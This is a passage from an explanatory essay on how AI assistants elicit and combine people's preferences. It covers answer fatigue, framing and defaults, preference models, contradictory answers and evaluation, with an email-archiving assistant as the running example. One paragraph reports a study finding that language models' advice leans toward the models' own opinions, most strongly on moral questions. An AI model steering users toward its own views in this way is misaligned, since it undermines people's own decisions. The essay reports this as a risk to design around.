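| 2 | 15% | 8 | – |
| 3 | 20% | 12 | 78% |
| 4 | 30% | 16 | – |
| 5 | 40% | 20 | 73% |
| 6 | 50% | 24 | – |
| 7 | 50% | 28 | 60% |

The even rounds have no result because they can end in a tie. Twelve questions give the best result. After 28, the assistant is less likely to have the right rule than after four, because careless late answers outvote careful early ones. If the error rate had stayed at 10%, as in the earlier calculation, every extra pair of rounds would have helped.

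The table also assumes that mistakes are random. An owner who clicks "archive" every time out of habit is right about most features but wrong about every one that protects a message, and those are the mistakes that do the most harm in the inbox.

### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to ask fewer questions and make each one settle more, as Prasad and colleagues designed PICK to do. This also helps with habituation, because when a question splits the candidates evenly, the person has no usual answer to fall back on. But with fewer questions, people give a larger share of their answers while still learning the task. In the forum exchange *Nr. of choice sets per respondent*, the choice researcher Michiel Bliemer calls this the main drawback of short surveys, since people often spend the first question working out what they are being asked. One or two practice questions might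 help, although in the experiment with presidential candidates the first answers were, if anything, the most predictable.

Yes-or-no questions take less effort than open ones, so they should delay tiredness, but they are also the easiest to answer without reading. Users of Claude Code who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans it presents. The difference suggests people will read one substantial proposal more carefully than a stream of small ones, though plans may instead be wrong more often or more a matter of taste. An assistant could present one archiving plan instead of 40 separate requests, but the owner would then have to spot a bad detail inside a reasonable-looking plan.

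Check questions can reveal whether someone is still paying attention. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* examines the two most common kinds in choice surveys: asking the same question twice, and asking one where one option is better in every way. A repeated question is a weak test. An owner who errs one time in ten gives two different answers 18% of the time, while an owner who answers at random does so only 50% of the time. An owner who always clicks "archive" passes every time. A question with an obvious answer catches that owner, such as whether to archive a message from the lawyer whose mail they have said never to archive. Each check uses up some of the owner's patience, and an owner who recognises one may feel that the assistant is testing them.

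Spreading questions over several days gives a person's attention time to recover. The students who installed apps were more careful again after a day or more without warnings, though not enough to stop the overall decline. Asking about five emails a day may therefore get better answers than asking about 35 on Sunday evening. But the inbox stays unsorted for a week, and the owner may apply a different standard on Friday than on Monday.

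The assistant can also remember an answer instead of asking again. Weinberger and Felt tested this in Chrome with 1.6 million warnings, varying how long the browser remembered that a user had overridden a warning for a particular site. They measured how often people heeded warnings and how often people heeded one they had previously overridden, which the researchers called regret.

| How long Chrome remembered | Warnings heeded | Regret |
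|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Part of the rise in the middle column came from Chrome no longer showing people the warnings they always overrode, which would have raised the share they heeded even if they had paid no more attention than before. The regret column shows the drawback of remembering answers for longer, since mistakes are remembered for longer too. Chrome adopted one week as a compromise. An email assistant could similarly remember "archive this newsletter" for a while before asking again, with a shorter period for anything it deletes.

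If late answers are less reliable, the assistant can keep them but give them less weight. For an answer with error rate e, the right weight in a two-way vote is ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 for an error rate of 10%, 1.4 for 20%, 0.4 for 40%, and 0 for 50%. With these weights, the results of the invented session above never get worse as questions are added. The chance of getting all four features right is 78% after 12 questions and 79% after both 20 and 28. Because the last 16 questions add only about one percentage point, it would be kinder to stop at 12.

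Weighting also requires an estimate of how fast this owner's answers deteriorate, which the assistant can get only by asking check questions. A standard discount for late answers could easily be wrong, since some people's answers are still improving by then. In the surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed, adjusting for changes in noise made little or no difference to the main results. Weighting corrects only for random mistakes, so it can't recover the wishes of an owner who has stopped reading and clicks "archive" every time.

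## How wording, order and defaults change the answers

The way an assistant phrases a question can lead an owner to give an answer that goes against what they want, even if they read the question carefully. For example, an owner might say yes to "Shall I tidy away messages with attachments?" but no to "Shall I move messages with attachments out of your inbox?", although both questions describe archiving. This is a framing effect, a change of answer caused by wording, order or a default while the facts stay the same.

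Asking a question several times and taking the majority answer corrects most random slips, but it doesn't remove a framing effect, which pushes every answer in the same direction. If the words "tidy away" always flip the answer about attachments, asking five times gives the same wrong answer five times. An assistant that expects one random slip in ten would put the odds at 59,049 to 1 in favour of archiving. Repetition also amplifies the effect of a weaker bias. If the wording leads the owner to the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong 68% of the time.

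### The classic experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that about 70% chose the certain option when it was described as lives saved, and about 20% when it was described as deaths. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently under the other wording.

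Later studies have still found the effect, though it is usually smaller. When 36 teams repeated the experiment for a 2014 project, they found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. One objection was that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", in which case the two versions do not state the same facts. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested more precise wording in *Exactly* (2013) and still found the effect.

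To test whether wording affects people less when the subject is real to them, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans about COVID rules in autumn 2020. The gap between the two wordings was only about five percentage points, which could be chance. But most of the 11 other estimates from that year were at least as large as the 2014 result. In Gaines's survey, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID, although that group was too small to rule out chance. These results give little sign that people who care about a decision are less affected by its wording.

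The type of question can matter as much as its wording. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that participants had too little reason to answer carefully. They repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money at stake, and the reversals remained. An assistant that asks which of two messages the owner would rather keep may likewise get a different ranking from one that asks for importance scores.

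Even an irrelevant number, called an anchor, can influence an answer. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so their prices looked sensible relative to each other even though the overall level was partly arbitrary.

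This result has proved less robust than the other two. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. A threefold difference is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant should expect. But the orderly prices are a useful warning that answers can be consistent with one another and still depend on the first question. An owner who is first asked "Should I keep contracts for five years?" may go on to give shorter periods for invoices and shorter ones still for newsletters. All of these periods might have been half as long if the first question had mentioned two years.

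Question order has similar effects. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans said Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy when they were asked about him first, compared with 57% when they had just answered the same question about Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% to 60% when the question about him came second. People apparently judged each man partly by comparison with the other.

### Is there a true answer to recover?

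One explanation of these results is that a person already has a preference and the question distorts it. If so, the assistant should look for the question that distorts it least, or measure the distortion and correct for it, as researchers have tried to do for splitting bias. The other explanation, which Slovic set out in 1995, is that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time. In that case, the owner had no view about attachments before the assistant asked, and averaging a "yes" to one wording with a "no" to the other does not reveal one.

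Preference reversals are easier to explain if people construct their preferences when asked, because neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the accurate method. Gaines retells a story of Kahneman's in which Tversky gave the disease problem to public-health officials. The wording swayed them too, and they responded with "embarrassed silence" when told. This also suggests construction, because someone with a settled preference should be able to say which of the two answers was the mistake.

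Not all preferences are like this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from genuine preferences to answers that reflect no preference at all. Genuine preferences stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and they predict what people do. People give answers that reflect no preference to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Constructed preferences lie in between and carry some information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, for example, it is often reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A. The inbox owner's rule about the lawyer is probably a genuine preference, but their verdict on a two-year-old invoice may be constructed when they are asked.

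Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings of the kind developers use to train language models. They found that it skewed the ratings in particular directions, so averaging would not remove it. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Some of that change may reflect real differences of opinion, since leaving out raters also removes their views.

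The two explanations give an assistant different goals. If the owner already has a preference, the assistant should ask questions that elicit it accurately. If the owner is forming the preference while answering, accuracy has no clear meaning, and the assistant can only try to give the relevant facts, avoid pushing the owner towards one answer, and allow a chance to reconsider. A sensible assistant would prepare for both cases, because it cannot tell in advance which preferences the owner will form while answering.

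### Recommended answers become defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors, and when they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed.

When an AI assistant recommends an answer, as the "grill me" instruction requires for every question, the recommendation acts much like a default. It is often good advice, and accepting it saves effort. But when an owner accepts it, the assistant can't tell whether they wanted that option, had no view, or preferred something else but didn't object.

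Suppose an assistant recommends archiving messages with attachments, and there is a 50% chance that the owner wants them kept. Suppose also that an owner who wants them kept accepts the recommendation 40% of the time. An "archive" answer is then right only 71% of the time, while a "keep" answer is always right. An assistant that recommends answers should therefore treat agreement as weaker evidence than disagreement. If an owner would accept any recommendation, their agreement provides no information about what they want.

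The recommendations can also lean towards the model's own opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found this bias in language models' advice. It was strongest on moral questions and weakest on public policy, where the advice mostly followed the view the user had expressed. The bias hardly matters for newsletters, but it could matter when someone planning an app has to decide how much data to collect about its users.

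An assistant can influence people without recommending anything, because they infer from its questions what is worth caring about. One participant in the social media study described below had asked for posts about two sports teams and said nothing about tone. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or whether some "fan excitement/hype" was acceptable. The participant answered "factual" and rated this essential. The question may have reminded them of a preference they already had, or they may have formed one because it offered two options. They later preferred the resulting posts for being more exact, which is consistent with both explanations.

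People also check recommendations less closely after answering questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions first. Some recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by suggesting a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one. Those who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, and the others accepted 39%. The group that answered questions accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault concerned a topic the questions had covered (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%).

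They also felt that the assistant understood them better. The recommendations took their answers into account, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a better-fitting reply. Either way, an owner who has answered a leading question about attachments may be less likely to notice that the attachments are gone.

### Does being questioned change what people want?

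The best recent evidence comes from *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 400 people described a feed of posts they would like to see on the social network Bluesky. GPT-5 then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, topics, and qualities such as tone. The other half wrote a second description, with written advice to consider the same things. A language model used each description to select posts, and participants compared their first and second feeds without being told which was which.

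| Second step | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Second written description | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped. People who were interviewed approved of 56% of the posts in their second feed, up from 50% in their first. But they also became harder to please, rating the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did, even though the same procedure produced both groups' first feeds. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.36 times as great among people who weren't interviewed.

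Part of this could be a contrast effect, since the first feed appeared beside a better one. But the interviewed group gave lower ratings to the second feed too. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. The interview therefore seems to have both improved the feed and raised people's standards for it. Interviewed people liked their new feed more than their old one, but no more than the other group liked theirs.

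In the GATE experiment, by contrast, answering questions did not seem to shift people's preferences. In their 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues compared people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had written a paragraph, and found that similar proportions of the two groups said yes to each held-out case.

The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues counted yes-or-no answers, while Popowski and colleagues used a seven-point scale, which can show a weaker "yes". The GATE comparison would also miss changes that cancel out, such as one person moving from yes to no and another from no to yes. GATE's questions lasted at most five minutes, and its topics may have left people less room to develop new standards. Together the experiments suggest that a short set of questions rarely shifts a whole group's answers in one direction, but that a longer interview can make individuals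 more demanding.

Many participants in the feed study adopted GPT-5's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 12 people used AI-generated apps with marks that pointed out choices, such as another way to lay out a list. Participants said that 63% of the preferences they rated came from seeing a mark rather than from something already on their minds, though people can be wrong about where their preferences come from. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the original if they hadn't seen the alternatives.

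### Standards that move during grading

Preferences can also change because of the examples people judge. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade the output of a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. They needed criteria for grading, but had to see some output before they knew what those criteria were. The researchers called the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones.

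Adding a criterion usually looks like learning, because the output shows people a problem they had not foreseen. Reinterpreting an existing one is harder to judge. Two participants began by requiring that every name the model extracted be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do.

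Later research has kept the idea but has not settled whether such changes are genuine drift or a reaction to the particular outputs people happened to see, a question that *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts that people discover criteria as they go, and presents a scoring tool that derives its rules from examples. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, since new outputs can always prompt new criteria.

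In the inbox example, the owner's answers depend partly on which 30 messages the assistant shows first. An owner who sees mostly junk may become stricter about everything, and their early verdicts may not match the standard they apply an hour later. PICK checks new candidates against all earlier judgments, which assumes that those judgments still hold.

### Four remedies

**Asking in two frames** can expose a bias that repeating the same wording would hide. The assistant could ask about tidying attachments away, and later about moving them out of the inbox. It can be more confident if the answers agree. If they differ, it should show the owner both answers and a real message rather than average them.

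Putting both descriptions into one question is less reliable. When Gaines tested a question that mentioned both lives saved and deaths, people chose the certain option more often than under either description alone. With separate questions, people who recognise a repeat may try to be consistent. One of Shankar's participants twice gave output a bad grade only to match earlier grades. Asking everything twice also doubles the work, so it is best kept for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

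**Random order** works well in surveys because the effects of different orders cancel out across many people. It helps much less when one owner answers once, since chance only decides which order biases the answer. It is more useful within a session, where the assistant can shuffle each list of options and detect whether the owner always picks the first one.

**Withholding recommendations** makes an answer more informative, but takes away help that people need. In the feed study, written advice without tailored suggestions produced almost no improvement. A reasonable compromise is to offer several options without marking a favourite, and give a recommendation with reasons only after the owner answers. The list should include "no preference", because surveys get very different answers when people can say they don't know. Options can also be made to look provisional, since Kim and colleagues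 found that people thought rough sketches were easier to change, while a polished design made it hard to imagine anything else.

**Allowing revision** is the only one of the four that addresses preferences people form during the process. Popowski and colleagues recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people change earlier answers before a system does anything costly. Their own system let people make changes before it built the feed, but not after they had seen it, when they would have known more. People also used the system for only one session, so nobody knows whether the stricter standards lasted.

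Zheng and colleagues found that people who have answered questions check less, so an edit button may not be enough. After a week, the assistant could instead show the owner a few early answers, each beside a message it had archived because of that answer. If the owner changes an answer, the assistant should ask why before it applies the change widely. "I forgot that contracts come as attachments" is a reason to correct the rule, while "I suppose most of them are fine" may mean the owner has got used to the assistant's mistakes.

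## Combining the answers into one account of what is wanted

Even after the owner has corrected a few answers, they cover only a small part of the inbox. To handle the rest, the assistant has to combine the answers into a preference model. Relying on small judgments makes sense only if that model still reflects what the owner wanted, and it may not, even when every answer is sincere and careful.

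### Three ways to combine answers

The simplest way to combine the answers is to eliminate candidates, as PICK does. Suppose the owner keeps a stranger's invoice in March and archives a very similar one in May. None of the 16 inbox rules fits both answers, so strict elimination leaves no candidate. In PICK, a candidate can survive one such conflict because it is eliminated only after two downvotes. A Bayesian assistant lowers a candidate's probability but keeps the candidate. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) keeps a running score for each group of programs that behave alike, though its comparisons of outputs come from a language model rather than a person.

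The second way is to score each message by a weighted sum of its features, as in conjoint analysis. To find the weights, the assistant shows the owner pairs of messages and asks which one they would rather keep. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, links the scores to the choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. When the scores are weighted sums, the formula is also called a logit or logistic model.

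Suppose the weights are 1.5 for a known sender, 1.0 for an attachment, 0.5 for being less than a month old and 0.2 for being unread. Message A is recent and comes from a known sender, so it scores 2.0. Message B is an old, unread message from a stranger with an attachment, so it scores 1.2. The probability that the owner would rather keep A than B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. In practice the assistant starts with the owner's actual choices and searches for the weights that make them most probable.

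The model also multiplies odds to predict comparisons that the owner never made. If the owner prefers A to B with odds of 7 to 3, and B to C with the same odds, they should prefer A to C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time.

Contradictory answers bring the scores closer together. If the owner compares two messages twice and picks each of them once, the best-fitting difference between the messages' scores is zero. This is reasonable if the two messages matter about equally or if one answer was a slip. But if the owner changed their mind between the two answers, the scores reflect an average of the old and new policies that the owner may never have held.

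The third way is to have a language model read the transcript and predict what the person would say about new cases, as GPT-4 did in the GATE experiment. Nobody has to list the features beforehand, and the model can use remarks such as "only because the tax office may ask". How it handles contradictions depends on its instructions and its own judgment. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), a model updates a written summary of someone's preferences after new choices, and its instructions include "removing conflicting parts". In *LILO* (2025), a model reads a person's written feedback and must infer which text they would prefer in every pair, with no ties. Either set of instructions could erase the owner's real doubt about invoices without the owner noticing.

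Some systems use a language model to interpret what a person says and conventional software to do the calculations. In *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a traveller's conversation into scores, such as 5 points for museums and 1 for markets. A conventional solver then finds the best route within the traveller's time limit, and the traveller can review the route and ask for changes.

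### When features matter only together

A weighted sum can mispredict choices when the importance of one feature depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose the owner values attachments from known senders but doesn't care about attachments from strangers. The assistant shows pairs of messages that differ only in whether they have an attachment. The owner picks the message with the attachment 95% of the time when both come from known senders, but 50% of the time when both come from strangers. The sum has only one weight for attachments, so it makes the same prediction for both kinds of pair. If the assistant asks about each kind equally often, the best-fitting prediction is 72.5%, which is too low for known senders and too high for strangers.

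A cutoff can solve this particular problem. If a known sender and an attachment each have a weight of 1, and messages stay in the inbox only if they score above 1.5, the assistant keeps exactly the messages that have both.

But suppose the owner also wants to keep recent messages that they haven't read. The weights for "known sender" and "attachment" must add up to more than the cutoff, and so must the weights for "recent" and "unread", so the four together must exceed twice the cutoff. The owner would still archive a message whose only features are a known sender and a recent date, and one whose only features are an attachment and being unread. Each of those pairs must fall below the cutoff, so the same four weights must also total less than twice the cutoff, and no set of weights can meet both conditions.

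The usual remedy is to add a weight for each pair of features that applies only when both are present. Four features form six pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190, and the assistant needs answers to estimate each extra weight. Adding weights for combinations of three and four features as well makes all 65,536 inbox rules possible again.

### How people choose between kidney patients

Interviews suggest that interactions are common in moral decisions. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Each participant made three such choices and explained their reasons. The descriptions covered the years of life the patient would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious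 crimes.

Half the participants used a threshold or some other rule that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because even one child losing a parent causes enormous suffering. Two said that dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. Another looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependents only if those were close. Someone else gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

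Some people also changed their views as they talked. One had said working hours shouldn't matter, then found themselves using hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said weighing features was closest to what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more.

These accounts are imperfect evidence of how people decide, because people can misreport their own reasons, as the trolley experiments showed. Two of the three comparisons also came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers, so everyday choices may be more orderly. Still, if someone says that dependents matter only when they are young, a formula with one fixed weight for dependents doesn't match that person's stated rule.

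### When a wrong model leads to bad questions

The preference model can also affect which questions the assistant asks. In active learning, a program chooses each question based on earlier answers, so a wrong model may lead it to choose unhelpful questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. The program always fitted a weighted sum, even when the simulated person decided in some other way. The table compares active learning with randomly chosen questions.

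| How the simulated person decides | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with mistakes mostly on close choices | Better, with a Bayesian method |
| Weights that vary from one question to the next | Mostly no better |
| A few interactions among many features | Better |
| Many interactions | About the same |
| If-then rules with few features | The same or worse |
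| New preferences after 20 or 30 answers, with ten features | Often the same or worse |

The last case is difficult for active learning because the program has chosen its questions to suit preferences the person no longer holds. With five features instead of ten, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning.

The simulations show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Keswani and colleagues also describe a study in which real people compared kidney patients in ten daily sessions. For some comparisons repeated every day, people departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time, and many people's weights changed considerably between sessions. An assistant that spreads its questions over a week could face the same problem.

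### Why a wrong formula can still predict well

A strong reply to these objections is that a weighted sum can predict well even if nobody reasons that way, as Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants for graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon correlated only 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college correlated 0.48 with the staff ratings. The committee's figure came from only 23 students, but other studies gave similar results.

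Dawes explained that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. The exact weights hardly matter. In five studies, random weights with the right signs did about as well on average as weights inferred from the judges' own decisions.

In one of the five studies, participants estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The true value came from multiplying these properties in pairs and adding the results, so it depended entirely on interactions. An equally weighted sum of the properties, which ignores interactions, still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the participants' estimates.

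The sum worked because more of each property always meant a higher value. Dawes required this condition, and an inbox may not meet it. Being unread could be a reason to keep a message from a colleague but to archive a newsletter the owner never opens. A single weight for "unread", positive or negative, would be wrong for one of them.

Dawes was also mostly predicting outcomes such as grades, where a consistent formula can beat an inconsistent expert. In elicitation, the standard is what the person wants, so treating an owner's exception for contracts as noise makes the model worse. Dawes defended correlation as a measure partly because most of the decisions in question involve picking the best from a group, but an email assistant has to decide about every message. A formula that ranks nearly all messages correctly can still archive an important contract.

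*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It compares an ordinary weighted sum with a model that first learns how a person treats each feature, including thresholds and some interactions, and then adds up the results. The table shows the share of new choices that each model predicted correctly.

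| Whose choices | Weighted sum | Model with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people, first kidney study | 90% | 90% |
| 40 people, second kidney study | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated people using rules from the interviews | 85% | 89% |

For real people, the weighted sum was almost as accurate as the more flexible model, which supports Dawes. But it could still misrepresent how someone decides. In the flexible model of one participant's choices, extra years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum missed this, yet its accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% for the flexible model. Missing such a rule may be acceptable in a film recommender, but it is a bigger problem if the participant wants to check the model's reasoning, because the weighted sum would show them a rule they don't follow.

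### When the parts and the conclusion disagree

Answers can also conflict even when the formula is correct. Suppose the owner will delete a folder of old project mail only if the project is finished and everything important is saved elsewhere. The owner is unsure about both conditions, so the assistant asks on three different days.

| Day | Is the project finished? | Is everything saved elsewhere? | Delete the folder? |
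|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | yes | yes |
| Wednesday | yes | no | no |
| Friday | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each day's answers are consistent with one another. But an assistant that takes the majority answer on each condition will delete the folder, while one that takes the majority answer on deletion will keep it.

List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They were writing about groups, but the arithmetic is the same for one person who answers on several occasions. They started from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. If the judges' answers follow the pattern in the table, the defendant loses when the court votes on each condition but wins when it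 votes directly on liability.

The conflict can be even sharper with three conditions. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each worker rejects a different one of the three conditions for the plan, so all three oppose it, even though each condition has a majority of two to one.

The dilemma is most likely when the person is unsure. If the owner says yes to each condition two times in three, independently each time, three sittings produce the dilemma about 13% of the time, compared with about 4% if the owner says yes nine times in ten.

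List and Pettit proved that any voting method that accepts every consistent set of answers, counts all voters equally and settles every question in the same way will sometimes leave a question undecided or produce contradictory results. Avoiding this requires relaxing one of these requirements, and some are easier for one person to relax than for a group.

An owner can reasonably let Friday's answers replace Monday's if they have learned something in between, whereas a group may object if one member's view overrides everyone else's. The assistant can also give priority to one kind of question. It should rely on the conditions if the owner knows the facts but tends to lose track of how they fit together, and on the direct answers if the owner has reasons that the conditions leave out. For a permanent action such as deletion, it could require the owner to say yes on all three days.

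The best response is usually to show the owner the conflict. The owner may realise that a client could reopen the project, or that deletion depends on a third condition nobody mentioned. An assistant that asks only about the conditions would never discover the conflict, so when a mistake would be serious, it should also ask directly about the action.

### Turning the answers back into words

The assistant can also write out what it has inferred and let the owner correct it. This helps because a single choice can have several explanations. An owner who keeps a recent contract from a colleague may care about the date, the sender, the attachment or some combination.

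*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that finds a few meaningful dimensions in a set of choices and describes each one in ordinary language. The method ties each description to a direction in the model's internal representation, so people can read what the model has inferred and edit it in real time. In head-to-head comparisons, participants preferred the method's profiles and judged its predictions more accurate.

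A readable statement offers much of what a written specification does, including a way to cover cases that the questions missed. If the statement reads "Keep attachments from known senders and archive everything else", the owner can add "but keep calendar invitations" without judging any invitations. The owner also only has to correct a draft, rather than think of every feature alone.

How easily an assistant can produce such a statement depends on how it combined the answers. If it eliminated candidate rules, the one left is often short enough to state directly. A list of weights is harder to check, since people in the kidney interviews couldn't say exactly how much each feature counted. The assistant could describe consequences instead, such as "An old message from a known sender stays, even without an attachment." A language model's summary of the transcript may sound right without matching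 how the assistant sorts mail. Correcting the summary helps only if the assistant then follows the edited text.

People may also approve a statement too easily, as they did with AttriFy's definitions of good essays. Breaking the statement into separate decisions, as in Aporia's editable list, makes the wrong part easier to find. An example beside each clause would help too, especially a message the owner might not expect the clause to cover.

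The statement should include unresolved contradictions. For the two invoices, the assistant could write, "You kept one in March and archived one in May, so I will leave invoices in the inbox until you decide." The owner might reply that the first was for work and the second was personal, a distinction missing from the original four features.

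## Testing whether the result is what the person wanted

A rule that sounds right can still sort mail badly, so the owner needs a way to check that the assistant's preference model does what they wanted before the assistant applies it to thousands of messages. The table lists five tests, each with a case in which the assistant passes but the owner still gets a bad result.

| Yardstick | How the assistant can pass and still fail the owner |
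|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out cases | The owner keeps 5 of 100 test messages. An assistant that archives everything matches 95 of the 100 verdicts and loses all five messages. |
| Agreement with later answers | The owner wrongly believes that archived mail still appears on their phone. They give the same answers in March as in January, and the assistant matches both sets. |
| Choice between finished results | The owner compares two sorted inboxes and picks the emptier one. It is emptier because a contract is missing, and a missing message is hard to notice. |
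| Satisfaction after use | The owner is happy for six months, until the tax office asks for an invoice that the assistant deleted. |
| Endorsement after reflection | The owner thinks it over and approves "archive everything older than a month", because they would like to be that organised. They then search the archive every day. |

Most experiments use held-out cases, as GATE did, because a computer can score thousands of them. But the overall match rate can hide the mistakes that matter. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, each participant labelled 100 YouTube comments as a test set and wanted to remove about 35 on average, so a filter that removed nothing would have matched about 65% of the labels. Participants built filters by labelling examples, by writing rules and by writing prompts. The three kinds of filter did not differ reliably in match rate, but those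 built from prompts caught about 20 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than those built from labelled examples. An owner afraid of losing contracts should likewise check what share of the important messages the assistant keeps.

### The ceiling set by inconsistency

If an owner keeps a message on Monday and archives the same message on Friday, no fixed rule can match both answers. This limits how well any preference model can score.

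Suppose the owner judges the same messages twice and gives the same answer in 85% of cases. They may always give the same answer on 70% of messages and choose at random between two options on the other 30%. Random answers agree half the time, so the total is 70 + 15 = 85%. The best possible model gets all of the consistent cases right and half of the others, so it also scores 85%.

But the inconsistency may instead be spread evenly across messages. Suppose the owner has a usual answer for every message and gives it with probability s. Two answers to the same message then agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is 85% when s is about 92%. A model that always predicts the usual answer would be right 92% of the time. The highest accuracy a model can reach for this owner is therefore between 85% and 92%. A model that matches 85% of new answers may already be at that limit, or it may be up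 to seven points below it.

### How often people change a moral judgment

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this inconsistency directly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the ten-session study of kidney patients mentioned earlier. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of those pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make repeats harder to recognise.

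In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in elderly dependents, waiting time, working hours, obesity and the years of life they would gain. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed answers from the 52 who completed at least half the questions. Each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so someone who attended every session saw it 20 times.

A person's stability on a pair is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and simpler patient descriptions, stability on the one controversial pair was 90%.

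These figures make answers look more consistent than they are, because stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. The averages and the spread between people suggest that two answers to the same controversial pair would agree only about 80% of the time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one controversial pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People also changed their choices more often when the weights fitted to those choices gave the two patients nearly equal scores. Some may have been indifferent between the two. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick a different one each day without changing their mind, although the choice matters a great deal to the patients.

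People answer close calls least consistently. This is a problem for methods that choose their questions carefully, because close calls also reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

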